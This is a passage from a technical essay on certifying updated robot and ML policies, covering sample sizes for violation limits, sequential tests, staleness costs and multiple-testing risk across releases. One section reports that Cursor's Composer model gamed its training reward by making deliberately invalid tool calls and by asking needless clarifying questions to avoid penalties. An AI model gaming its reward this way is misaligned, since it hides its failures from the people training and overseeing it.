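The spread also affects monitoring. If a release's true miss rate were exactly 10%, its daily misses would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 6.7. Chance variation in a calibration set of 500 episodes raises the standard deviation to about 9.5, so 65 misses in a day is weaker evidence of a problem than it would be with a standard deviation of 6.7.

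Comparing predictors requires episodes separate from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that choosing between two models by their error on the calibration set voids the coverage guarantee.

### A limit on violations

The simplest test of a violation limit approves a candidate only if it has no violations at all. Suppose the candidate's true violation rate is p. The chance of n independent episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit p and an accepted error probability δ, engineers need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

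n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the test takes 59 episodes for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the limit. A candidate at or above the limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a candidate that passed is safe can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad candidates the developers test.

The zero-violation test also rejects many good candidates. A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. Engineers can improve its chances by running more episodes and allowing a few violations. For each number of allowed violations, they choose the smallest number of episodes at which a candidate with a 1% rate would pass at most 5% of the time.

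| Violations allowed | Episodes | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |

The gate's power is the probability that it passes a good candidate. With 773 episodes, the gate has good power for candidates well below the limit, but it rejects more than half of those with a true violation rate of 0.5%. With the warehouse's 500 episodes, the gate allows only one violation, while the weaker rule described earlier allows four. The stricter gate would pass a candidate with a true rate of 0.2% about 74% of the time.

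*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program and can only observe its behaviour. For a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence, its test needs 45 episodes if none fail, 132 if three fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. The observed failure rate in the last case is 4.4%, so telling a policy slightly below the limit from one slightly above it takes thousands of episodes. Developers can therefore do much less testing if they aim for a failure rate well below the limit.

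### A year of gates

The operator pays for these episodes again with every candidate, including those that fail. The table assumes 52 candidates a year and 95% confidence.

| Limit | Episodes, none allowed | Episodes, three allowed | Yearly total, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 153 | 7,956 |
| 1% | 299 | 773 | 40,196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,752 | 403,104 |

The warehouse can supervise 36,500 episodes a year, slightly too few for a weekly gate at 1% with three violations allowed. A year of weekly gates at 0.1% would need more than twice the 182,500 episodes the whole fleet runs in that time. For an injury limit of one in a million episodes, a single candidate would need about three million episodes without an injury, which would take the whole fleet 16 years. Nobody can test such a limit directly for each release, so an operator has to rely on other evidence, such as a speed limit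 or a guard that makes the injury physically unlikely whichever policy is running.

Longer episodes also increase the robot time each release needs. If moving a crate takes three minutes, 773 episodes take about 39 hours. If an episode is an eight-hour shift, they take 6,184 hours. Cutting each shift into short pieces doesn't solve this, because the pieces share stock, floor conditions and earlier mistakes and so aren't independent.

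Separate claims about subgroups multiply the number of episodes needed again. If one crate in seven holds glass, 500 ordinary episodes include about 71 glass crates. Even if none of them breaks, the operator can conclude only that the violation rate for glass is below about 4%. Showing that it is below 1%, with three violations allowed, takes 773 glass crates, or about 5,400 episodes of ordinary traffic. Deliberately sending glass crates to the candidate requires fewer episodes, but engineers then have to weight the results for glass and other crates by their normal shares of traffic when they estimate the overall rate.

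The same episodes can test several limits, since each episode can record damage, delay and collisions. If the candidate must meet all the limits, engineers don't need a stricter confidence level for each one, because a candidate that breaks any limit would still have to pass the test for that limit. But a good candidate is more likely to fail when it has more tests to pass. With five independent limits and a 93% chance of passing the test for each, it passes the whole gate only 70% of the time. Raising this to about 90% would take 1,049 episodes, with up to five violations of each limit allowed.

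Engineers who test several settings and keep whichever ones pass do need a higher confidence level for each test, as they do with several candidates. GS and colleagues test each policy under nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, so they divide δ by nine. With the same correction, a zero-violation test for a 1% limit at 95% overall confidence would need 517 episodes in each setting instead of 299, for a total of 4,653.

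*ROBOGATE* (2026), a gate for robot policies, requires a policy to meet thresholds on five measures at once, including no collisions and an observed drop rate of at most 3%. Such thresholds are easy to understand, but how much they show depends on the number of episodes. In 100 episodes, a policy with a true drop rate of 4% would meet the 3% threshold about 43% of the time, and a record of no collisions would show only that the collision rate is below about 3%.

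### What researchers spend on tests

Published trial counts for physical robots are much smaller than the tables above require. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) write in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers can usually run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene after each trial and large policies run slowly. Sixty trials without a failure would barely be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

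Calibrating a failure detector takes a similar effort. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* used fifty successful runs per simulated task, which also required manual filtering because some runs completed the task but with unacceptable behaviour such as jitter. *EqC* (2026), which studies robots that keep learning new tasks, used 1,203 runs to calibrate its failure detectors but only 50 runs in its test on a physical robot, half of which were failures. Those 50 runs are useful for checking whether a detector can tell failures from successes, but they provide almost no information about rare violations.

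Language systems are quicker to check because a person can judge an answer in seconds. Mouzouni's 50 to 100 judgments per system and task are practical even for frequent releases. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of answers judged, so a system that gets all 50 out of 50 right scores 98.0%. Mouzouni also reports that early stopping cuts costs by about half, but it does so by reducing how many repeated answers the model generates, and people still have to make the same number of judgments.

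### Where the episodes can come from

*Physical AI* describes a sequence of checks for updating a fleet of laboratory robots. Engineers first check the software interfaces, then replay recorded data, run simulations and connect real hardware to a simulated environment. A small group of robots runs supervised trials only after these checks. The early checks require few resources and can reject a bad candidate before it handles a crate, but they don't replace the later ones.

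**Simulation** can supply thousands of episodes overnight. Running more episodes reduces random error, but not errors in the simulator itself. If real crates break in 2% of episodes and simulated ones in 0.5%, a million simulated episodes will give a precise estimate of about 0.5%, which is a quarter of the real rate. Simulated results can also be sensitive to small changes in the assumed conditions. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated episodes per setting with a policy trained to reach a goal safely. The policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 38.9% with moderate random noise added to its observations.

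Simulation can still reduce the number of real trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) match each real trial with a simulated copy. They estimate real performance as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the first average covers many simulated trials and the second only the matched pairs. The second term corrects the simulator's bias. The method saves real trials only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores themselves.

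The method was tested on a robot arm that picks up and places objects, using 60 matched pairs of real and simulated trials at a time. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise estimate by over 25%. With a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was close to zero, and adding more simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. All three tests estimated average performance. The saving would probably be smaller for a 1% violation limit, because a policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 55% chance of showing no violations in 60 real trials, which leaves little information for correcting the simulator.

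**Silent running** gives the candidate the same camera images and measurements as the current release, but only the release controls the robot. Engineers can use all 500 daily episodes this way, at no risk to the crates, to find crashes, impossible commands and situations where the two policies disagree. The log shows what the candidate would have done, but not what would have happened as a result. Once the two policies choose different actions, the rest of the recording shows situations that the release created. Simeone and colleagues treat such "what if" questions as a separate problem of counterfactual analysis. Reweighting can answer some of them if the release sometimes took the actions the candidate would choose.

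Silent running can certify a very small update on its own. If neither policy acts at random and both would give identical commands throughout an episode, the outcome would have been the same. The candidate's violation rate is therefore at most

(share of episodes with full agreement and a violation) + (share with any disagreement).

If these shares are 0.3% and 0.5%, the candidate's rate is at most 0.8%, apart from sampling error. But useful updates usually change the robot's commands in far more than 0.5% of episodes, and the formula then gives a limit too high to be useful.

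**Supervised trials** produce real outcomes, so they are the main source of episodes for a release gate. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) still treats real trials as the gold standard because simulators don't fully match real images and physics. Supervised trials represent normal work only if they use typical crates, aisles and robots. If all 773 episodes come from one robot with a new gripper, they support a claim only about that robot. *Physical AI* warns that differences in camera position, fingertip wear and controller settings can change how the same policy behaves, so the trials should cover the range of hardware and tasks in the fleet.

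**Gradual exposure** gives the candidate a growing share of real traffic without a person watching each episode. It tests the candidate under normal conditions, but any violations cause real damage. *Physical AI* points out that a spilled laboratory sample remains lost after the operator restores the old version.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) uses a form of this. For the skills that an update should improve, the robot tries the candidate first and falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement if necessary. After a trial period, the system compares the candidate's success rate with the old policy's recent rate, checks that the robot hasn't lost earlier skills, and then adopts or removes the candidate. This is a practical way to find improvements but a weak basis for certification, because the fallback can hide the candidate's failures and comparing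 two different periods mixes the effect of the update with any drift. The system would avoid both problems if it assigned each crate at random to the candidate or the current release and recorded every fallback as a candidate failure.

Even a fair trial with real crates can miss problems that appear only at full scale. During the warehouse gate, the candidate handles a fifth of the traffic and meets mostly robots running the old release. After approval, every robot it meets runs the new one. If the new policy tends to wait for others to pass, two robots might block each other, which rarely happened during the test.

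### Comparing two policies on the same crates

Engineers can often use fewer episodes by running the candidate and the current release from the same starting conditions, with the same type of crate on the same shelf. Some crates are difficult for both policies, so if each policy is tested on a separate group of crates, one may look worse only because it received more of the difficult ones.

Let c be the share of starting conditions in which only the candidate fails, and r the share in which only the release fails. The difference between their failure rates is c − r, and its variance per pair is

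c + r − (c − r)².

Cases in which both succeed or both fail add nothing to the variance. Suppose the release needs a second attempt to grip 20% of crates, the candidate needs one for 15%, and both need one for the same 12%. Then only the release needs a second attempt for 8% of crates (r), and only the candidate does for 3% (c). For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a 5% error rate, engineers would need about 711 separate episodes of each policy or about 266 pairs, which is over 60% fewer episodes.

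The number of episodes saved depends on how well staff can recreate the starting conditions. If the first run dents the crate, the second policy has a harder task, so engineers should use an identical crate for the second run and randomize which policy goes first. Randomness also makes the two runs less comparable. Badithela and colleagues found that repeated trials from the same starting point can end differently because of small changes in lighting or object position.

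A paired test can show that the candidate is better than the current release, but both may still be above the 1% limit. Pairing is therefore most useful for deciding whether an update is worth releasing, and the operator still needs to test separately whether the candidate meets the limit.

### Stopping early

Engineers can stop a test as soon as the candidate fails, which saves episodes and crates and can't cause a false approval. If the gate allows three violations in 773 episodes, they can reject the candidate at the fourth. A candidate with a 2% violation rate reaches its fourth violation after 200 episodes on average, and one with a 10% rate after 40.

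Extending a failed test raises the overall error rate. Suppose a candidate has one violation in 299 episodes, so engineers continue to 473, where the table's limit is one violation. If it fails again, they continue to 628 episodes, where the limit is two, and then to 773, where it is three. Each test has an error rate of 5% on its own, but a candidate with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the four points about 11% of the time.

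Sequential tests avoid this problem by accounting for repeated checks from the start. For the warehouse limit, engineers could start a score at 1, then multiply it by 0.998/0.99 after each episode without a violation and by 0.2 after each violation. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a violation rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. Engineers approve the candidate if the score ever reaches 20. For a candidate at or above the 1% limit, the expected score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

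With this rule, a candidate without violations passes after 373 episodes, and each violation adds about 200 more. A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.2% needs about 620 episodes on average, compared with 773 for the fixed test. One with a true rate of 0.5% may never pass, even though it meets the limit, so the operator should set a maximum number of episodes.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a similar score to compare two policies. Their method, N-SCORE, multiplies the score after each pair of trials by

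1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair counts, and the method adjusts it using earlier results only. Pairs with equal results leave the score unchanged. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and results of either success or failure, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough to reach 20, if no pair goes the other way.

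The method was applied to recorded trials of two robot policies, one with broad pretraining and one trained for a single task. A fixed test would have used 2,000 simulated trials and 500 physical ones across ten task comparisons.

| Test | Simulated trials | Physical trials | Undecided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 2,000 | 500 | not reported |
| STEP, an earlier sequential test, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 | 4 of 10 |
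| N-SCORE, partial credit for completed steps | 598 | 286 | 2 of 10 |

Most of the extra saving came from the finer measure. A score for partly completed tasks gives more information than a record of success or failure, so fewer trials can distinguish the two policies. The warehouse could use its 0 to 100 damage score in the same way. But a candidate can have lower average damage and still cause more violations, for example if it handles most crates gently and occasionally drops one. So the finer score helps choose between versions, but can't replace the count of episodes above 50.

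Early stopping also saves less when the policies are close. The undecided comparisons used every available trial, 200 per policy in simulation or 50 on the physical robot. In the warehouse, the two-day inspection delay reduces the saving further, because the candidate runs about 200 more episodes before engineers see the outcome that ends the test. The guarantee also requires independent trials under the same conditions, so engineers can't run all the easy crates first and stop as soon as the candidate looks good.

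## What waiting for certification costs

While a candidate policy is being certified, the fleet keeps running an older one. Even if the older policy still meets its safety limit, the operator misses any improvements the candidate would have brought. The size of this loss depends on how old the deployed policy is and how quickly a policy of that age falls behind.

### The age of the policy in use

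A 1% limit with three violations allowed requires 773 supervised episodes, which take 7.7 days to collect at 100 a day. The last outcomes arrive two days later. Counting violations and computing the bound take minutes. People then have to review the result, and if that takes a few hours, the whole gate takes about ten days. If an outside body has to approve the release, review can easily become the longest part.

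Let G be the gate time and R the interval between releases. Counting from the end of its training, a release is G days old when it enters service and G + R days old when the next one replaces it. Its average age in use is therefore

G + R/2.

*CoArena* (2026), which rates AI agents from a stream of judgments, uses similar arithmetic. If it recomputes the ratings every Δ hours and each computation takes c hours, every judgment affects the ratings within Δ + c hours.

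In the warehouse, a new candidate arrives every 7 days, but supervisors need 7.7 days to collect the test episodes for each one. If engineers test every candidate in order, each waits 0.73 days longer than the one before, and the 52nd waits 37 days for its first test episode. To keep the wait from growing, engineers have to skip some candidates or change the gate.

| Schedule | Gate time | Days between releases | Average age |
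|---|---|---|---|
| 773 episodes, every second candidate | 10 days | 14 | 17 days |
| 773 episodes, newest candidate whenever supervisors are free | 10 days, after waiting 3.5 on average | 7.7 | 17 days |
| 500 episodes, every candidate | 7 days | 7 | 11 days |
| 773 episodes at 200 a day, every candidate | 6 days | 7 | 10 days |

The first two schedules keep the fleet equally up to date, but the first uses 45% fewer supervised episodes. It releases less often, but testing starts as soon as each candidate arrives.

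These figures assume that every candidate passes. If each passes with probability p, independently of the others, the average age becomes G + R(2 − p)/(2p). Of candidates with a true violation rate of 0.2%, 93% pass the 773-episode gate, and the average age under the first schedule rises to 18 days. Only 74% pass the 500-episode gate, which gives an average age of 13 days. The 500-episode gate therefore keeps the fleet more up to date, even though it rejects more good candidates.

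### From age to lost performance

If training improves the policy at a constant rate of v per day, a fleet whose policy is A days old loses v × A on average. Suppose each day of further training lowers the share of crates that need a second attempt by 0.1 percentage points. An average age of 17 days then costs 1.7 points, or between eight and nine extra second attempts a day. Under continuous updating with one update a day, the average age is half a day and the loss is negligible. (Both regimes train on outcomes that are already two days old, so that lag doesn't affect the comparison.)

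The same formula applies to steady drift if v is the rate at which a frozen policy gets worse. Under the first schedule, a release is 24 days old when the next one replaces it. A release with a violation rate of 0.2% at the end of training will pass 1% before then if drift adds more than about 0.033 percentage points a day. After a sudden change, the average wait for a release trained under the new conditions is also at least G + R/2, or 17 days.

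Assuming a constant rate of improvement tends to overstate the loss from waiting, because learning usually slows as a policy matures. The same wait therefore gives up less improvement each year. If updates bring no improvement, as in the self-driving experiments by Li and colleagues, waiting for them sacrifices no performance.

### When to skip candidates

Testing also takes work. Let c be the cost of one gate and h the extra daily loss for each additional day of age. Only two parts of the average daily cost depend on the interval R, the testing cost c/R and the cost of age hR/2. Their sum is smallest at

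R = √(2c/h).

At three minutes per crate, a gate with 773 episodes takes about 39 hours of supervision. In the example above, each day of the policy's age adds an average of 0.5 second attempts per day. If a second attempt also takes three minutes, the best interval between gates is about 56 days, so engineers should test only every eighth candidate. If the policy improved ten times as fast, the best interval would be about 18 days.

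Skipping candidates can also reduce risk. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) plan update times before anyone knows how good future candidates will be. Their method maximises expected performance subject to a limit on harmful updates, which replace a policy with a worse one. If candidates improve on average, the best plan is to install the newest one at each update and skip those in between.

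The analysis treats improvement as a steady trend plus random noise. Over h weeks, the trend adds μh and the noise has a standard deviation of σ√h, so the newer policy is worse with probability Φ(−(μ/σ)√h), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the average weekly improvement is half the standard deviation of the weekly noise, an update after one week makes the policy worse 31% of the time, compared with 16% after four weeks and 2.3% after 16 weeks.

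The best interval is roughly proportional to (σ/μ)², so doubling the noise makes it about four times as long. Tightening the budget has less effect, because the interval grows only with the logarithm of the budget's inverse. In the simulation with the clearest improvements, the planned schedule kept 82% of the gain from updating every period with a budget of 0.01 expected harmful updates, while the best fixed interval kept 53%.

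The method assumes that the population stays the same and that the choice of deployed policy doesn't affect later training data. It also counts harmful updates regardless of how harmful they are. A fleet operator could use it to decide which candidates to test, but would still need the gate to check the violation limit.

### A five-hour cycle

Software can move through a gate much faster. Cursor's coding tool uses the company's own AI model, Composer, to edit programs at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can deploy a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours.

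Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs evaluations on the new checkpoint, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the checkpoint if it finds no significant regressions.

Cursor freezes each checkpoint and tests it quickly before release, so its updates are still gated. But the test provides no statistical certificate, since Cursor states no limit on the probability that a worse checkpoint will pass.

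Cursor also ran A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users. Jackson and colleagues report that with Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how precise these gains are.

Their main argument for speed is that a short cycle keeps nearly all the training data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same model that is being trained. They expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps users. A slow gate therefore also worsens the next candidate's training data, because while a warehouse candidate waits, most new episodes come from the older release.

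The fast cycle also produced two reward exploits. Composer sometimes calls tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the editing rate collapsed.

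Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulation would. That is plausible for a coding assistant, where a user can reject a bad edit. In the warehouse, people might discover a trick only after the policy has broken some crates.

### Slow outcomes

Composer receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor expects longer tasks to make feedback less frequent. Many systems already wait much longer for feedback. In online advertising, for example, a purchase may come long after the click that led to it. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between using recent records that are still incomplete and using complete records that are old.

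Partial outcomes can shorten the wait. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports an A/B test at the music service Spotify, where the outcome was how much a user engaged with a newly discovered item over 60 days. The existing method learned only from complete 60-day records, so it had to give newer items a fixed default score. The new method used each day's activity as it arrived and brought large benefits.

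The warehouse could do something similar with a camera at the packing station. If the camera showed damage, engineers could reject a candidate the same day. But they would still have to wait for the inspectors before approving one, because a crate that looks intact may have broken contents.

### How quickly models go stale

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested how often a model needs changing. They used about 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018 and predicted which borrowers would default. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010, then compared four ways of maintaining it over the next nine years. They set the costs themselves, at five units for a retraining and one for a recalibration.

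| Maintenance | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act only when drift is large enough | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a borrower who defaults a higher risk score than one who repays. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. The last rule could leave the model unchanged, recalibrate it, retrain it, or both recalibrate and retrain it, depending on the drift and the model's recent performance. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice, which gave 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at 27% of the cost.

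Yearly recalibration made the predicted probabilities more accurate on average, but it didn't improve the ranking and made performance less steady. In the warehouse, recalibrating the damage bound of an existing release takes only about three days, but it doesn't reduce breakage. The fleet produces enough episodes in just over one day, and the outcomes take two more.

The case for acting only on drift is weaker than it looks in the table. The volatility confidence intervals overlap, there are only nine yearly periods, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using those same years. An operator who had to set the thresholds in advance might do worse.

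Advertising models age much faster. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze an ad-ranking model and tested it up to four days after its last training data. Its advantage over the production system shrank roughly linearly, by about 0.05 percentage points a day, even though its user data stayed current. For comparison, the new design reduced prediction error by 0.81% in the main offline test. The company now updates the model every day, and the version in use is one to two days behind the latest training data.

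Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) at the Russian technology company Yandex measured the effects of an outdated model and outdated user summaries separately in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*. A model six months old lost 3.40 points of its gain over the production system, while user summaries five days old reduced the gain by only 0.38 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than frequently refreshing the summaries. Per day of age, however, the outdated summaries reduced the gain about four times as much as the outdated model did (0.076 points against 0.019). An operator with a frozen policy should therefore keep the policy's inputs, such as the warehouse's stock list and map, up to date.

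Some recommendation systems lose accuracy within an hour. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, compared a model that received no updates for an hour with one updated every ten minutes. On three data sets, one of them from ByteDance, the average AUC was 0.19%, 1.29% and 2.24% lower without updates. Installing an update can also cause delay, since sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a fast network takes more than 26 minutes.

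These rates differ too much to give an estimate for robots. A warehouse operator can measure its own rate by continuing to use an older release on a small, random share of crates and comparing its performance with the current release's over time.

### Why a few changes can be enough

Under stable conditions, a learner needs few policy changes. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, such as several ways of gripping a crate. Regret here is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the learner can react to every outcome, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as √T over T episodes.

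In a batched bandit, the learner can change its behaviour only between batches. In each batch it tries the remaining options equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. After t₁ episodes, it can detect differences down to about 1/√t₁. Any option it keeps therefore costs at most about that much per episode, and a second batch that ends at episode t₂ costs at most t₂/√t₁. The costs are balanced if each batch loses about the same amount a, which gives

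t₁ = a, t₂ = a√t₁, t₃ = a√t₂, and so on up to T.

For M batches, a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). T is 182,500 for a year of warehouse episodes. The table leaves out constant factors, logarithmic factors and the inspection delay.

| Batches | Regret | Policy changes after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182,500 | none |
| 2 | 3,200 | 6 days |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 and 65 days |
| 4 | 640 | 1, 32 and 163 days |
| One per episode | 430 | every episode |

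Three well-timed changes in a year thus come within a factor of about 1.5 of learning after every episode. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) showed that about log₂ log T batches are enough for the √T rate. That formula gives 3.6 for a year of warehouse episodes and only 4.4 for a billion episodes. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options and proved that the number of batches must grow at this rate, even if the learner chooses the timing as it goes. Much lower regret is possible when the options differ clearly, but it takes roughly log T batches.

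A frozen release can carry out such a batch, because a policy that picks among several grips at random is still one policy. The whole mixture, including the worse grips, would then have to pass the certification gate.

Reinforcement learning has similar results for tasks with many steps. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm with regret proportional to √T whose number of policy changes grows as HSA log log T, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of possible situations and A the number of actions. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm whose number of policy changes grows slightly faster, in proportion to log T, but whose guarantee applies after a shorter initial period.

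The number of changes required can be large even if it grows slowly over time. Qiao and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose average regret tends to zero needs at least on the order of HSA changes. With 50 steps, 100 situations and 10 actions, HSA is 50,000, while a weekly gate allows 52 changes a year. A robot that works from camera images faces vastly more than 100 situations, so it can learn with few changes only if experience in one situation carries over to others.

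### When deployment changes the data

Frequent changes can even slow learning if each one alters the data the learner receives. For example, warehouse staff might pack crates differently once they see how a new release handles them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of learning under such feedback: greedy deployment, which installs an updated model after every sample, and lazy deployment, which updates a copy on many samples before installing it.

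Both methods converge to a stable model, meaning one that is the best choice for the data it produces, if the feedback is weak enough. To bring the expected squared error down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ samples and 1/δ deployments. If the number of samples collected before the k-th deployment grows as k^α, lazy deployment needs about (1/δ)^(1/α) deployments and slightly more than (1/δ)^(1+1/α) samples. With δ = 0.0001 and α = 4, and ignoring constants, lazy deployment needs ten deployments and at least 100,000 samples, while greedy deployment needs 10,000 deployments and 10,000 samples.

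In simulations, greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment when the model had little effect on the data, and worse when the effect was strong. In one simulation, loan applicants adjusted their details to improve their credit scores. When applicants could change their details a great deal, lazy deployment did clearly better, and collecting more samples between deployments helped further. A slow release cycle can therefore help learning as well as testing, but only if the policy strongly influences its own data.

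### The stationarity assumption

All these results assume that the underlying problem stays the same. In the bandit results, each option's rewards always come from one distribution. In the reinforcement learning results, the effects of an action in a given situation never change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues let the model affect the data, but assume that the same model always produces the same data.

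*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds outside drift to this last setting. Part of the data responds to the deployed model, and the rest changes independently of it. For lazy deployment, the guaranteed limit on total loss, relative to the stable model of each moment, grows with the total distance that the stable model moves. If the stable model keeps moving at a steady pace, the limit grows in proportion to time, however much data the learner collects. The analysis assumes that conditions change only between deployments, so it leaves out the loss from drift during a long wait.

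When conditions drift, the number of useful releases depends on how often they change. Under the four-batch schedule, the policy last changes on day 163 and then stays the same for over 200 days. If heavier stock arrives on day 170, the fleet needs another release, and the operator will wait at least ten days for it to pass the gate.

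## How a series of approved releases can still go wrong

The gate limits the chance that any one unsafe candidate passes, but a fleet goes through many candidates over several years. Even if the test at every step is valid, an unsafe version can still reach service, and the latest version can be worse than the first.

### Many tests, one error rate

In a test of 773 episodes that allows three violations, a candidate with a violation rate just above the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers test 20 such candidates, each on new episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) has the same problem when it is run repeatedly. After k runs, each with an error probability of δ, the chance of at least one bad policy could be as high as kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1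 after 20 runs and no longer guarantees anything.

The 64% figure is a worst case because it applies to candidates barely above the limit. A candidate with a true violation rate of 1.5% passes about 0.3% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% passes about once in 7,600 attempts. Monitoring should also expose a release with a 2% rate within days, since it would cause about 70 violations in its first week of full traffic, compared with 35 at the limit.

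The share of unsafe releases also depends on candidate quality. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are just above the limit and the other 20 have a violation rate of 0.2%. On average, the gate passes 4 of the 80 (5%) and 18.6 of the 20 (93%), so about 18% of releases are unsafe. If the proportions were reversed, with 20 unsafe candidates and 80 safe ones, the figure would be 1.3%. A pool of mostly poor candidates is plausible, since Li and colleagues found no measurable improvement from any of their self-driving updates.

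*SNPL* (2025) lists corrections for multiple tests among the standard ways to certify one of many candidate policies. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the chance of any unsafe release at 5% over 20 candidates, engineers allow each test an error rate of 0.25%. A test that allows no violations then takes 597 episodes instead of 299. A test that allows three takes 1,185 instead of 773, and running those 1,185 episodes under supervision takes almost 12 days. A candidate with a violation rate of 0.2% passes this longer test 79% of the time, compared with 93% for the shorter one.

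The number of episodes each test needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so engineers can cap the total error rate even for an endless series. For example, they could give the k-th candidate an error rate of 5%/(k(k+1)), because these rates never add up to more than 5%. After ten years of weekly candidates, the test that allows no violations would take 1,543 episodes. But a candidate with a violation rate of 0.2% would pass it only about 5% of the time. To pass such candidates more often, engineers would have to allow some violations and run many more episodes.

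### Approving the luckiest calibration

An operator may also want the gate to approve only candidates with low predicted bounds. Such a gate favours candidates whose calibration sets happened to contain few bad episodes.

Suppose many candidates behave identically, and engineers calibrate each on its own 500 episodes with a 99% target. Across all of them, about 1% of episodes are misses. If the operator releases only the tenth with the lowest bounds, the miss rate among those releases is about 1.9%. Real candidates differ, so a low bound partly reflects a policy whose damage really is low or easy to predict, and the effect is usually smaller. But marginal coverage limits only the probability that the gate approves a candidate and its next episode is a miss. Among releases, therefore,

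P(miss | release) ≤ α / P(release).

If the gate approves one candidate in ten and α is 1%, this allows a miss rate of up to 10%.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) measured a related effect in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*. They calibrated 400 models on the same 500 protein records and chose the one with the narrowest prediction intervals. Coverage was 88.1%, against a target of 90%. In simulations with only 100 calibration points, coverage fell much further as the number of models grew.

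One remedy is a guarantee conditional on the calibration set. Using the 469th smallest of 500 scores as the threshold gives 95% confidence that all 20 candidates reach 90% coverage, so the guarantee holds whichever one the operator chooses. For a single candidate, the 462nd would be enough.

The other remedy is to use separate data for approval and calibration. In the protein experiment, splitting the 500 records this way restored coverage to 90.2% but made the intervals 6% wider. Liang, Zhu and Barber also propose a method that avoids the split by including the new case in the selection, so that the new case is treated the same way as the calibration cases. This method gave 89.9% coverage with slightly narrower intervals than splitting.

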